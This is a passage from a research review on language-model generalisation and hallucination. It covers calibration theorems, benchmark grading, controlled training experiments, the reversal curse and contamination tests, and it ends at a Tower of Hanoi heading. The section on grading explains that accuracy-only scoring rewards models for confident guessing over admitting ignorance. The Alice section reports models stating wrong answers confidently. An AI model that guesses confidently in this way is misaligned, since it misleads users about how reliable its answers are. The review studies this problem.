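The judge can fail in two ways. If it accepts a false text, the model writes that text with a probability above 1/E. The same text makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate in writing as to the error rate in judging. If the judge rejects valid texts, writing errors follow when the model is calibrated. A calibrated model gives the texts below the threshold the same total probability as they have in the real source. The valid ones among them can have only a little of that probability, at most V/E, so the rest must go to errors. For birthdays that are missing from the corpus, the judge can do no better than chance, and an error rate of one half in judging means the model is wrong nearly every time it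 writes such a birthday.

This version is useful because the known causes of classification errors become causes of hallucination. One cause is using the wrong kind of model. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s, predicts each word from the two before it. It cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence beginning with "He", so if the two are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. Letter counting may be a modern example. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", perhaps because it receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing first, spelled the word out and answered correctly.

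Models can also answer wrongly because a question is unlike their training data. Asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, some models may answer the more familiar question about feathers and lead instead. Kalai and colleagues discuss this cause only informally, so their theory does not predict how often models will answer unfamiliar questions wrongly.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem. A base model learns how often people write that they don't know, which depends on what those people knew. If it said "I don't know" for every person whose birthday it had not seen, it would do so more often than that answer appears in the text, and it would no longer be calibrated in the sense of the theorem.

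Pre-training pushes models towards this kind of calibration. If δ is not zero, multiplying the probability of every text above the threshold by some constant, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1, would improve the model's predictions. Training should find such a simple improvement. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala note that this result comes from multiple-choice questions, not free writing.

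The theorem applies only to calibrated predictors of text, so a model that is not calibrated can avoid hallucinating. A model that admits ignorance about every birthday missing from its training data is badly calibrated in this technical sense, but it is what most users want. Kalai and Vempala wrote that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable.

### Later training: grading that rewards guessing

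Later training is supposed to make the base model more honest, so the bound does not explain why finished models still invent facts. Kalai and colleagues blame the way benchmarks grade models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". An answer with probability c of being right earns c points on average and abstaining earns none, so a model does better by guessing, even when its chance of being right is one in 365. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong grading. The tenth, WildBench, grades on a scale of 1 to 10, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

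*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the revised version published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes first, with 20.6% right against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini usually declined to answer. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

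Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with zero for abstaining. The expected score from answering is then

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if c is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Penalty | Expected score at confidence 0.6 | Expected score at confidence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
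| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

At a threshold of 0.75, for example, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. A model with confidence 0.6 should abstain, because its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. A model with confidence 0.8 should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT used to have them. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question and adopting the rule in established benchmarks, since a separate hallucination test has little influence if every other test rewards guessing. With the penalty stated, the same model can do well at every penalty level by guessing only when wrong answers carry no penalty.

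A test on SimpleQA compared ordinary grading with grading that stated a penalty for wrong answers. It used four models from late 2025 or earlier, each with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered all four scores, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61. When the questions stated a penalty of one point, the safeguard raised all four scores, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.46 to 0.55. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

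This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting such safeguards, but weaker evidence that grading makes finished models hallucinate, because the experiment did not compare models trained under the two kinds of grading. Training on the penalty rule has proved harder than one would expect from the formula. In one earlier attempt, the model ignored the stated threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced that failure to a step in the training algorithm that cancelled most of the differences between penalties. After they changed that step, a small model abstained more as the threshold rose, though at a threshold of 0.9 only about 81% of its answers were right.

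The proposal has been only partly adopted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) includes a "net score" of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding that rule to the prompts. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a benchmark for systems that look up documents before answering, deducts four points for an error, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 80%. It deliberately does not tell the systems about the penalty, because it is meant to measure how they behave as sold. That is a reasonable objection to stating the rule, and Kalai and colleagues partly accept it, conceding that users rarely specify a threshold and that a test that does so is less like ordinary use. They also acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining does not properly account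 for hedged answers such as "I would guess autumn".

### Any computable system: the inevitability theorem

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a much broader claim that does not depend on calibration, grading or the transformer. They treat a language model as any program that always produces an output, and the truth as a computable function that gives each question one correct answer. Under their definition, a model hallucinates if it still gets at least one question wrong however many examples it has trained on.

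Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models, including every stage of training of each, and list all the questions. Then define the truth so that it disagrees with the first model on the first question, with the second model on the second question, and so on:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
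|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is now wrong on at least one question. The list can include all programs that run in polynomial time, and so all current language models. If the correct answer to each question is instead chosen to differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, each model is wrong infinitely often. Xu and colleagues conclude that no model can eliminate its hallucinations by reasoning or by checking its own answers.

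The proof is valid, but it defines the truth by reference to the models' answers, and it does not show that this truth resembles anything people ask about. A model can also be wrong infinitely often without it mattering in practice. A model that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many, but hardly any user would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues along these lines. According to *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), this argument holds provided the training data are good and plentiful enough.

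The other reply is that a model may decline to answer. The formal definition allows each question one correct output, so "I don't know" normally counts as an error, although in ordinary usage it is not a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers what it can look up or calculate, such as the chemical symbol for gold or 3 + 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and say that their theorem does not apply to models that receive outside knowledge, for example from a database or a search engine. Their remaining claim is that any model without such help will be wrong in some possible world if it answers some questions outside its training data. This is hard to dispute, since a finite set of examples always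 fits more than one rule.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that a system can trivially avoid hallucination by abstaining on everything, so the substantive question is how many inputs it can be guaranteed to answer correctly without ever hallucinating. The database program does badly by that measure because it can answer only what its stored answers and calculator cover. Theorists including Jon Kleinberg and Alkis Kalavasis have studied a related trade-off in text generation. For broad classes of formal languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

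## Controlled training experiments: models whose training data are fully known

Many rules can fit the examples a network is trained on, so researchers need to know exactly what those examples were to find out which rule it learned. Some researchers train a small model from scratch on data they generate themselves. Others take a model that has already been trained and fine-tune it on invented facts, which cannot have been in its earlier training data. In both cases, they leave out one kind of example and then test the model on it, as Lake and Baroni did with "jump". Most of the models are small and the tasks artificial, so applying the results to a model such as Claude or Gemini requires further argument.

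### New maps and longer paths

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, taught transformers to find shortest paths on grid maps with some connections blocked. They first trained eight-layer networks on random walks over all the maps, including the test maps, so that the networks learned which points were neighbours. Then they fine-tuned the networks on shortest paths from a single map of 2,000 points. Each question named a start and an end, and the answer was a string of compass directions such as "E S E E". The networks answered without writing out any reasoning first.

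The networks also found over 90% of shortest paths on other maps, as long as the paths were no longer than those in training. These maps shared no points with the training map and differed from it in size and in the share of blocked connections. The networks had learned the layout of these maps from the random walks, and they combined it in a new way with a skill learned on the training map. The result is hard to attribute to stored answers, because the networks had not been trained on any questions about these maps.

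Success fell to 77.4% on paths of 21 to 30 steps and to 53.0% on paths of 31 to 40. Some decline is expected because longer paths give the network more chances to make a mistake. To measure how much of the decline this explains, Tong and colleagues cut each long path into two parts of familiar length and gave the network each part as a separate question.

| | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
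| One part solved | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Both parts solved | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole path solved, when both parts were | 81.1% | 58.9% |
| Whole path solved | 77.4% | 53.0% |

The network solved 53% of the longest paths, but it would have solved about 80% if mistakes in the parts were the only problem. It fell short mainly because it often failed to do both parts in one go even when it could do each separately (third row). Tong and colleagues call this recursive instability: a procedure that works for a familiar number of steps becomes unreliable when the network has to keep applying it, so errors build up faster than they would at a constant rate.

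The researchers could also vary the training data, the training method and the computation at answer time separately. With a small training budget, training on one solution to each of many questions gave 94% success on new maps, while training on 32 solutions to each of fewer questions gave 82%. The highest achievable success rate depended on coverage, the share of the map's points that occurred in the questions. Once coverage reached about 64%, success levelled off near 90%, whether each starting point came with 4 destinations or 128. When coverage was low, extra destinations could not make up for it and sometimes reduced success. A check on ordinary mathematics gave the same ranking. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, on about 1,000 problems from one category of a mathematics collection. Problems that used as many different sets of operations as possible raised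 its accuracy from 70% to 82%. More problems on fewer sets raised it to 74%, and ten solutions each to a smaller number of problems raised it to 72%.

Good coverage did not improve success on paths longer than those in the training data. Adding paths of 32 or 34 steps, as only about 1% of the training data, raised success at 30 steps to nearly 90%, but 30 steps was then within the training range. Adding paths of 22 or 24 steps helped little, even when they made up 12% of the data, and adding paths of 80 steps made the results worse.

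Reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct shortest path, prevented the overfitting that occurred when supervised training went on too long, but it never beat the best supervised network on new maps or on longer paths. Using more computation at answer time, by sampling ten answers and keeping the shortest, raised the success rate somewhat, but it still fell as paths got longer in much the same way.

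This seems to conflict with the work on reinforcement learning described earlier. In one experiment, Ran-Milo and colleagues rewarded a transformer only on problems that took at most four steps along a chain of 12 points, and it then solved problems that took up to eleven. A difference between the tasks could explain the different results, since the next move in a chain depends only on the current point, while the right move on a map with blocked connections may depend on an obstacle many steps ahead. Neither study tests this explanation.

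### New combinations of familiar parts

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, trained a transformer on a task close to the earlier example of a new rule, adding numbers without carrying. Given two strings of digits, the transformer had to repeat each one until both ended together, then add them digit by digit and drop the carries. For example, 123 and 12 become 123123 and 121212, and the answer is 244335. The training strings had 4 to 14 digits, but the researchers left out all 16 pairings in which both lengths were between 8 and 11. The training data still included each of these lengths, but only paired with lengths outside that range.

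The network got 94.7% right on pairings of lengths seen in training, 29.8% on missing pairings within the training range, and 22.6% when at least one string was shorter or longer than any in training. When only two pairings were missing, accuracy on them rose to 56.5%, but accuracy outside the range was almost unchanged at 22.7%. Increasing the number of layers from three to seven gave 57.2% on missing pairings and 32.7% outside the range. Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind do not learn the rule. Their results fit interpolation well, since denser data helped inside the range but not outside it. But the network saw only 105 pairings and had to write its answer without intermediate steps, so the experiment is weak evidence about a model that can first write out both repeated strings.

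In another experiment, changing the training data removed such a failure completely. The GPT-2-like networks in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) learned many single facts and some two-step combinations, such as those needed to answer where someone's mother was born. They then had to combine facts they had seen only singly. With the original training data, accuracy stayed near zero. When the data also included single facts in positions matching those they occupy in a combination, accuracy eventually reached 100%, but only after long training, a delay called grokking. SCAN had a similar contrast between "turn left" and "jump". In both cases, the architecture could support the combination, but the original data did not include examples of the part used in that position.

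In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) measured how far each test item lay from the training data. Their networks received 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and had to write a formula that produced them, such as sin(x) + x. The researchers listed about 7 million formulas with up to six operations and placed each one in a behaviour space, where formulas are close if their graphs have a similar shape, and a structure space, where they are close if they are built in a similar way. They then trained networks on a million formulas each, chosen for variety in behaviour, in structure or in both. The table gives the share of new formulas that each network got right at the first attempt.

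| Training set chosen for variety in | Test set varied in behaviour | Test set varied in structure | Test set varied in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 30.5% | 10.6% | 9.9% |
| Structure | 13.2% | 18.4% | 15.5% |
| Both | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.3% |

The network trained on both structural and behavioural variety scored about 19% on every kind of test. Voigt and colleagues describe this as a rise from about 10%, the score of the behaviour-trained network on kinds of test it was not trained for. Compared with the structure-trained network, the gain is only a few points. But the network trained on both did much worse than the behaviour-trained network on the kind of test that network was trained for.

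All three test sets cover the same range of formulas, but with different frequencies. In a stricter experiment, the researchers trained networks only on formulas near the centre of one of the spaces and tested them on formulas at the edge. Unfamiliar behaviour made no difference, with 13.1% right in both regions, but unfamiliar structure lowered success from 18.8% to 13.0%. So the networks could use familiar kinds of formula to produce curves unlike any in training, but had more trouble writing unfamiliar ones. Part of that drop may occur because unusual formulas are harder to find, whatever the network has trained on. Larger networks did better on every test, though each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computation, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar structure did not close.

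On the shifted tests, the formulas the networks solved were on average closer to the training data than the ones they missed. Voigt and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks retrieve and blend known examples. They suggest that high scores on programming benchmarks often come from the same process, because very large training sets contain examples close to most problems. A retrieval system would produce this pattern, but so would a system that had learned rules, if the distant formulas were also the complicated ones. The networks also wrote each formula without reasoning or checking it, although a formula in this task is easy to check against the 1,000 pairs.

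### The claim that written reasoning is a mirage

The experiments on maps, digits and formulas all required immediate answers. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained networks to write out their steps and still found sharp failures. They used two operations on strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the training examples showed the intermediate string.

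After training on three of the four possible sequences of operations, the network solved 100% of problems that used those sequences and 0.01% of problems that used the fourth. On the fourth, it wrote the correct intermediate steps and then gave the wrong answer. When the network had practised two operations in only one order and was tested on the other, it wrote the wrong steps, those of the order it had practised, but its final answers were all correct because these two operations give the same result in either order. Networks trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, often by adding or dropping letters to get back to four. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought can look like inference while reproducing patterns from the training data.

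The mismatch between steps and answers is good evidence that these networks had not learned to apply one operation after another. Two of the study's other results are less telling. In two conditions the network scored 0%, but there it had never met one of the operations in training, and no learner could perform an operation that it had neither seen nor had explained to it. The study also offers a theorem as support:

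test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a small correction

Here B is the largest possible error on any example, and Δ measures how different the test data are from the training data, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The theorem guarantees good results when Δ is small. For a sequence of operations that never occurred in training, Δ is 1, so the theorem allows an error as high as 2B, twice the largest possible error. The bound therefore allows complete failure on new combinations but does not predict it.

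The blogger Sean Goedecke objected in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* that a model of about 600,000 parameters is far too small to support conclusions about reasoning models, which became possible only once models were much more capable. Zhao and colleagues partly answer this in the fuller version of their study, where they train networks of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and fine-tune two already trained models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the same data. All of them show the same decline, so size alone does not explain it.

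Goedecke's other objections are stronger. The letter task follows a fixed procedure, so it doesn't test whether a model can try an approach, notice that it fails and switch to another, which is much of what reasoning models do. The study also doesn't compare the models with people, who reason worse outside their own field too. An early version of the study gave the example of a model that contradicted itself about whether the United States was founded in a leap year. In a journalist's test reported in The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that question correctly. A single question settles nothing, but the result is a reminder that the experiment concerns networks with very narrow training.

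That narrowness may be the main reason for the result. A network trained on three sequences of two operations can treat each sequence as a separate task without performing any worse on them. In the study's follow-up, the network quickly learned unseen sequences when they were added as about 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to similar patterns in the training data. It could also be that the network had already learned most of what the new sequences required.

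### Data diversity and learned rules

If narrow data cause such failures, more varied data should prevent them. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested this with patterns like the "ga na ga" that infants could recognise. Each problem contains one complete example and the start of another. The right continuation is "sun" after "fig oak fig, sun jar", which follows the pattern ABA, and "jar" after "fig oak oak, sun jar", which follows ABB. Li and Webb replaced the words with arbitrary symbols and trained networks with about 90 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2.

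In one version of the training data, half of the symbols occurred only in role A and the other half only in role B. A network could then identify the pattern by memorising which half the third symbol belonged to, without comparing it with the others. At test time Li and Webb swapped the two halves, so a network that had memorised roles would give the wrong answer, while one that compared symbols would be unaffected. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 symbols did almost perfectly on ordinary problems but failed on the swapped ones. Networks with larger vocabularies handled both. Memorising roles would also have worked on their training data, but with so many symbols, comparing them was apparently easier to learn.

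Li and Webb also computed the average difference in the networks' internal activity between ABA and ABB problems, then added or subtracted it at the third symbol of a new problem. If a network represents the pattern separately from the symbols, its answer should switch to the one the other pattern requires. In networks that had just learned the task from unbiased data, the answer switched in 0% of cases with 50 symbols, 5% with 100 and nearly all with 500 or more. With 100 symbols, raising the number of patterns from 2 to 10 increased the rate from 5% to 95%. Very long training eventually had a similar effect with the small vocabularies. A network with only half a million parameters used the abstract representation as soon as it had learned the task, even with 50 symbols, perhaps because it had too little capacity for the shortcut.

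The researchers then removed features of the transformer one at a time, ending with the attention mechanism. A plain network of stacked layers still learned the task, though it took about twice as many training steps, and with 10,000 symbols it passed the swapped test perfectly. They conclude that varied data matter more than architecture. This partly answers Marcus, whose networks could not learn to copy a digit that was always 0 in the training examples. It does not contradict him, because every symbol in Li and Webb's test had appeared in training in at least one role. Their network also used the same table of symbols for its input and output, whereas Marcus's networks learned each digit separately.

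A model still needs enough layers to transfer what it learns. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained transformers on random sequences in which one stretch of 10 to 19 symbols appeared twice, so the second occurrence could be predicted from the first. Some symbols were much more common than others in training, but the test sequences used all symbols equally often and repeated a stretch of 25 symbols. A network with one attention layer learned only to guess the common symbols. A network with two layers began the same way, then suddenly learned to copy the repeated stretch, and did so on the test sequences too.

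Suppose a sequence contains A, B, C and later A, B again. The first layer passes information from each position to the next, so the position of C carries a record that B came before it. At the second B, the second layer finds the position with a record of B and predicts the symbol there, C. Neither step depends on the particular symbols, so the method works on sequences that never occurred in training. Song and colleagues found that the copying ability appeared at the moment when the format the first layer writes came to match the format the second layer reads.

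The two-layer network needed varied data to learn even this simple rule. When the researchers drew the repeated stretches from a fixed pool of fewer than 740, the network did not learn to copy within 20,000 training steps. If the pool was small enough, it memorised the stretches instead. The copying mechanism is still clear evidence against the view that transformers can only interpolate between stored examples.

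### Facts learned in one direction

Models can also fail to transfer facts they have learned. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described one such failure, which they called the reversal curse. Models they fine-tuned on sentences such as "B's mother is A" could not then answer "Who is A's son?". The researchers invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", so that the facts would be new to the models. A model that had learned to give the description when shown the name could not produce the name when shown the description. This resembles the gaps in systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn expected of networks.

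The reversal curse depends on how the model receives the fact. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on sentences about the same invented celebrities, and put all of those sentences into the prompt of another copy. Both copies then had to choose the right name for a description. The copy with the sentences in its prompt was almost always right, while the fine-tuned copy was almost always wrong. The fine-tuned copy did worse than guessing because the wrong options included names that had come at the end of training sentences, and it chose those whatever the question was.

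A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning changes only the predictions the model is trained to make. If the name always comes first in the training text, the model is trained to predict the description from the name, but not the name from the description. When the sentence is in the prompt, however, the model can use attention to retrieve either part from the other.

The advantage of the prompt was smaller on other material. It was still noticeable for statements that use nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". On syllogisms such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", fine-tuning did better than chance and the prompt did much better. The researchers then built a larger body of knowledge, with 110 categories of animals and objects and their properties, and replaced the nouns, adjectives and verbs with nonsense. The fine-tuned model could reverse some of these facts,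 probably because other sentences gave it indirect support. For some categories, the text stated only which larger category they belonged to, and the model had to infer all their other properties. This remained very difficult, and having the material in the prompt hardly helped.

Lampinen and colleagues also had a model read the training material in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions, which they added to the fine-tuning data. A model trained on the enlarged set did much better, and in many of the tests it outperformed the model that had the original sentences in its prompt. The additions contained no new information, so the model could already draw the inferences, but fine-tuning on the original sentences alone did not make it do so.

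A user may therefore find that a model fails to use something it learned in training, yet reasons well about the same statement in a document. This also complicates the definition of "unseen", because a reversed fact follows logically from the training data but is not encoded in the model's weights. The comparison rests mainly on one model that is now two years old, and on multiple-choice tests.

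### Whether success on one test predicts success on another

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that passes one test on unfamiliar data is likely to pass the next. They used a classic language task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned seven models from the open OPT and OLMo2 families, with between 2.7 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 128 examples from one collection of sentence pairs. At many points during training, they tested each model on new items from that collection and on seven other collections.

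Scores on two tests may rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task in general. To account for this, the researchers used the score on the original collection to predict the scores on the others, then examined the differences between actual and predicted scores. If models had a general ability to handle unfamiliar data, a model that beat its predicted score on one test should have done so on the rest, but there was no such pattern. The differences for two tests could rise and fall together in one model and move in opposite directions in another, and larger models were no more consistent. The largest OPT model, after fine-tuning on one collection, got 86.0% right on a similar one and 49.7% on a collection called PAWS, where guessing gives 50%.

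A network that navigates new maps but fails on longer paths is therefore not an isolated case, and researchers who report a single test on unfamiliar data may get a different result from a second test. However, Boglioni and colleagues studied only one kind of task, and they could not establish from their checks whether the models had been pre-trained on any of the test datasets.

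## Altered and invented problems given to finished models

The developers of most commercial models don't publish their training data, so outside researchers need problems that are new whatever those data contain. One approach is to take a familiar problem and change details that should not matter, such as names and numbers. Another is to keep the problem but change the medium, for example by asking for a program in a rarely used language. If a model solves the familiar version but fails on the altered one, researchers infer that it relied on memory of particular texts or patterns rather than on a method that works for both.

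That inference is sound only if the two versions are otherwise equally hard. The new version may have larger numbers or more awkward wording, need a longer answer than the model can write, or have no solution at all. A small fall in the score may also be due to chance. The newest models in the studies below are from early 2026, and most are much older, so later models may not share these failures.

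### Looking for signs of contamination

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, review several ways to check whether a model has trained on a test. One is to write a new test of the same kind. When Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new questions. Another is to reorder the options in a multiple-choice test. This lowered accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU by up to 13%. Some benchmarks keep adding questions, so that testers can select those that appeared after a model's training ended. Yonatan Oren and colleagues developed a statistical test. If a model assigns a higher probability to a set of questions in their published order than in shuffled orders, it has probably trained on the published file.

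In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) noted that people scored higher on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, while the models they tested scored lower on the 2025 edition. One explanation is that the training data included the 2024 questions.

These checks can reveal that a model has trained on a particular test, but they are much less useful for detecting training on thousands of similar problems, which may raise its score just as much.

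### Alice's brothers and sisters

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, introduced a question that most adults find easy, and they extended the work in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026). The question states how many brothers and sisters Alice has, then asks, "How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. The researchers used four versions:

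| Version | Brothers | Sisters | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-4, in its June 2023 release, answered each version 60 times. It was right almost every time on version 4 and almost never on version 3. Across all versions, GPT-4o averaged 59% correct, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most of the other ordinary models were well below 40%, and Command R+ was never right. The usual wrong answer on version 3 was four, which leaves out Alice. Taking the most common of many answers would not have helped on such versions, because that answer was wrong.

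The researchers then kept the opening sentence and changed the question, asking how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer as the original question. Nearly all the models, including Command R+, answered these control questions almost perfectly. They could therefore read the sentence, add the numbers and count Alice as a girl, but they often failed to look at the family from the brother's side. That is an extra step, so the control questions are somewhat easier and don't prove that the failure is general. The difference between versions with different numbers is better evidence, because someone who knows to add one finds it no harder with four sisters than with one.

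Adding the sentence "Alice is female" raised the average scores, although the word "she" already indicated this. The models gave many wrong answers confidently, so an answer's tone was a poor guide to whether it was right on this problem. Command R+, for example, called one wrong conclusion "straightforward and clear". Asking models to check their work did not reliably help.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the question became public, and got nearly all the versions right. It did much worse on a related question that was not yet public, in which Alice and Bob are siblings and the prompt gives the number of her sisters and his brothers. The researchers suspected contamination and tested whether it could produce this pattern by fine-tuning a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original question. Its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions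 of that question but stayed low on the one about Alice and Bob. This shows that contamination could explain Claude's results, but not that it does, and a month is a short time for a new question to get into a model's training data.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, did better. To reduce the risk of contamination, Nezhurina and colleagues tested them on three newer problems. One replaces the siblings with male and female friends who are all friends with each other. The other two, about cousins and colleagues, are harder. On average across the three problems, the larger reasoning models mostly got 30% to 60% right, while the largest ordinary models stayed below 20%. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70%, and their scores varied little between versions. The table compares scores on the friends problem with scores on MATH-500,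 a set of competition problems far harder for people.

| Reasoning model | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-8B | 89.1% | 15.0% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

The "distilled" models are smaller models trained on reasoning written by a DeepSeek model. The last model's score of 0.3% is lower than guessing a small number would give, so it was probably making the same mistake every time. The problem is clumsily worded, and some models may have misread it, but the wording does not explain why DeepSeek-R1's results varied a lot between versions that differ only in their numbers. The study includes no models from 2026.

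### New names and numbers in school mathematics

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers. One question asks how long Claire will take to peel and sauté 90 shrimps if she can peel 6 a minute and sauté 30 in 10 minutes. The answer is 90/6 + (90/30) × 10 = 45 minutes. If Sophia peels 5 onions a minute, sautés 20 in 8 minutes and has 100 to cook, the same steps give 60 minutes. The researchers made 50 variants of each question and gave them to 25 models.

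Scores varied between sets of variants, and varied more when the numbers changed than when only the names did. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the scores on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that the models lacked genuine reasoning. But for some models, including GPT-4o and the small open model Llama 3 8B, scores on the variants were only negligibly lower.

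Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models, all open. Using a statistical model that allows some templates to be harder than others, they found a significant change in only 8. They also found that the numbers in the variants were on average larger than those in the originals, although the first study had said the range did not increase significantly. Accounting for the larger numbers removed the effect in 4 of those 8 models.

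A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, since 100 original questions are too few to detect a small one. Although 21 of 25 models scored lower on the variants, their results are not independent evidence of a drop, because all the models answered the same questions and larger numbers in the variants could have lowered all their scores.

The causes also differed between models. Microsoft's small model phi-2 did worse on the variants when it answered in words, but not when it wrote a Python function and left the arithmetic to a computer, so it probably struggled with the arithmetic rather than with working out the steps. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except that the models relied on learned patterns.

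Random variants may also make models look more reliable than they are. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched each template for the variants hardest for a given model. To estimate difficulty, they measured how far the model's internal activity while answering was from its activity on variants it had got right. For Llama 3.1 8B, this distance was greater for the wrong answer in about 80% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A measure based on the model's output probabilities ranked the pair correctly only 56% of the time, little better than chance. The search found sets of variants on which scores fell up to five times as much as on random ones. Some of this drop may again be due to arithmetic, because answers at a medium distance typically contained small calculation errors, but the most distant ones often contained serious reasoning errors.

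Both 2026 studies tested models from 2024 or earlier. They help explain what the original result meant, but they don't show how current models handle such variants.

Other alterations do change the answer. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), researchers changed a phrase in elementary school problems so that the familiar solution no longer applied. Scores for OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 fell by as much as 60%. This is more direct evidence of recall, because a model that gives the old answer is solving the original problem instead of the altered one. People make this mistake too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, although it was Noah's ark.

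### The Tower of Hanoi

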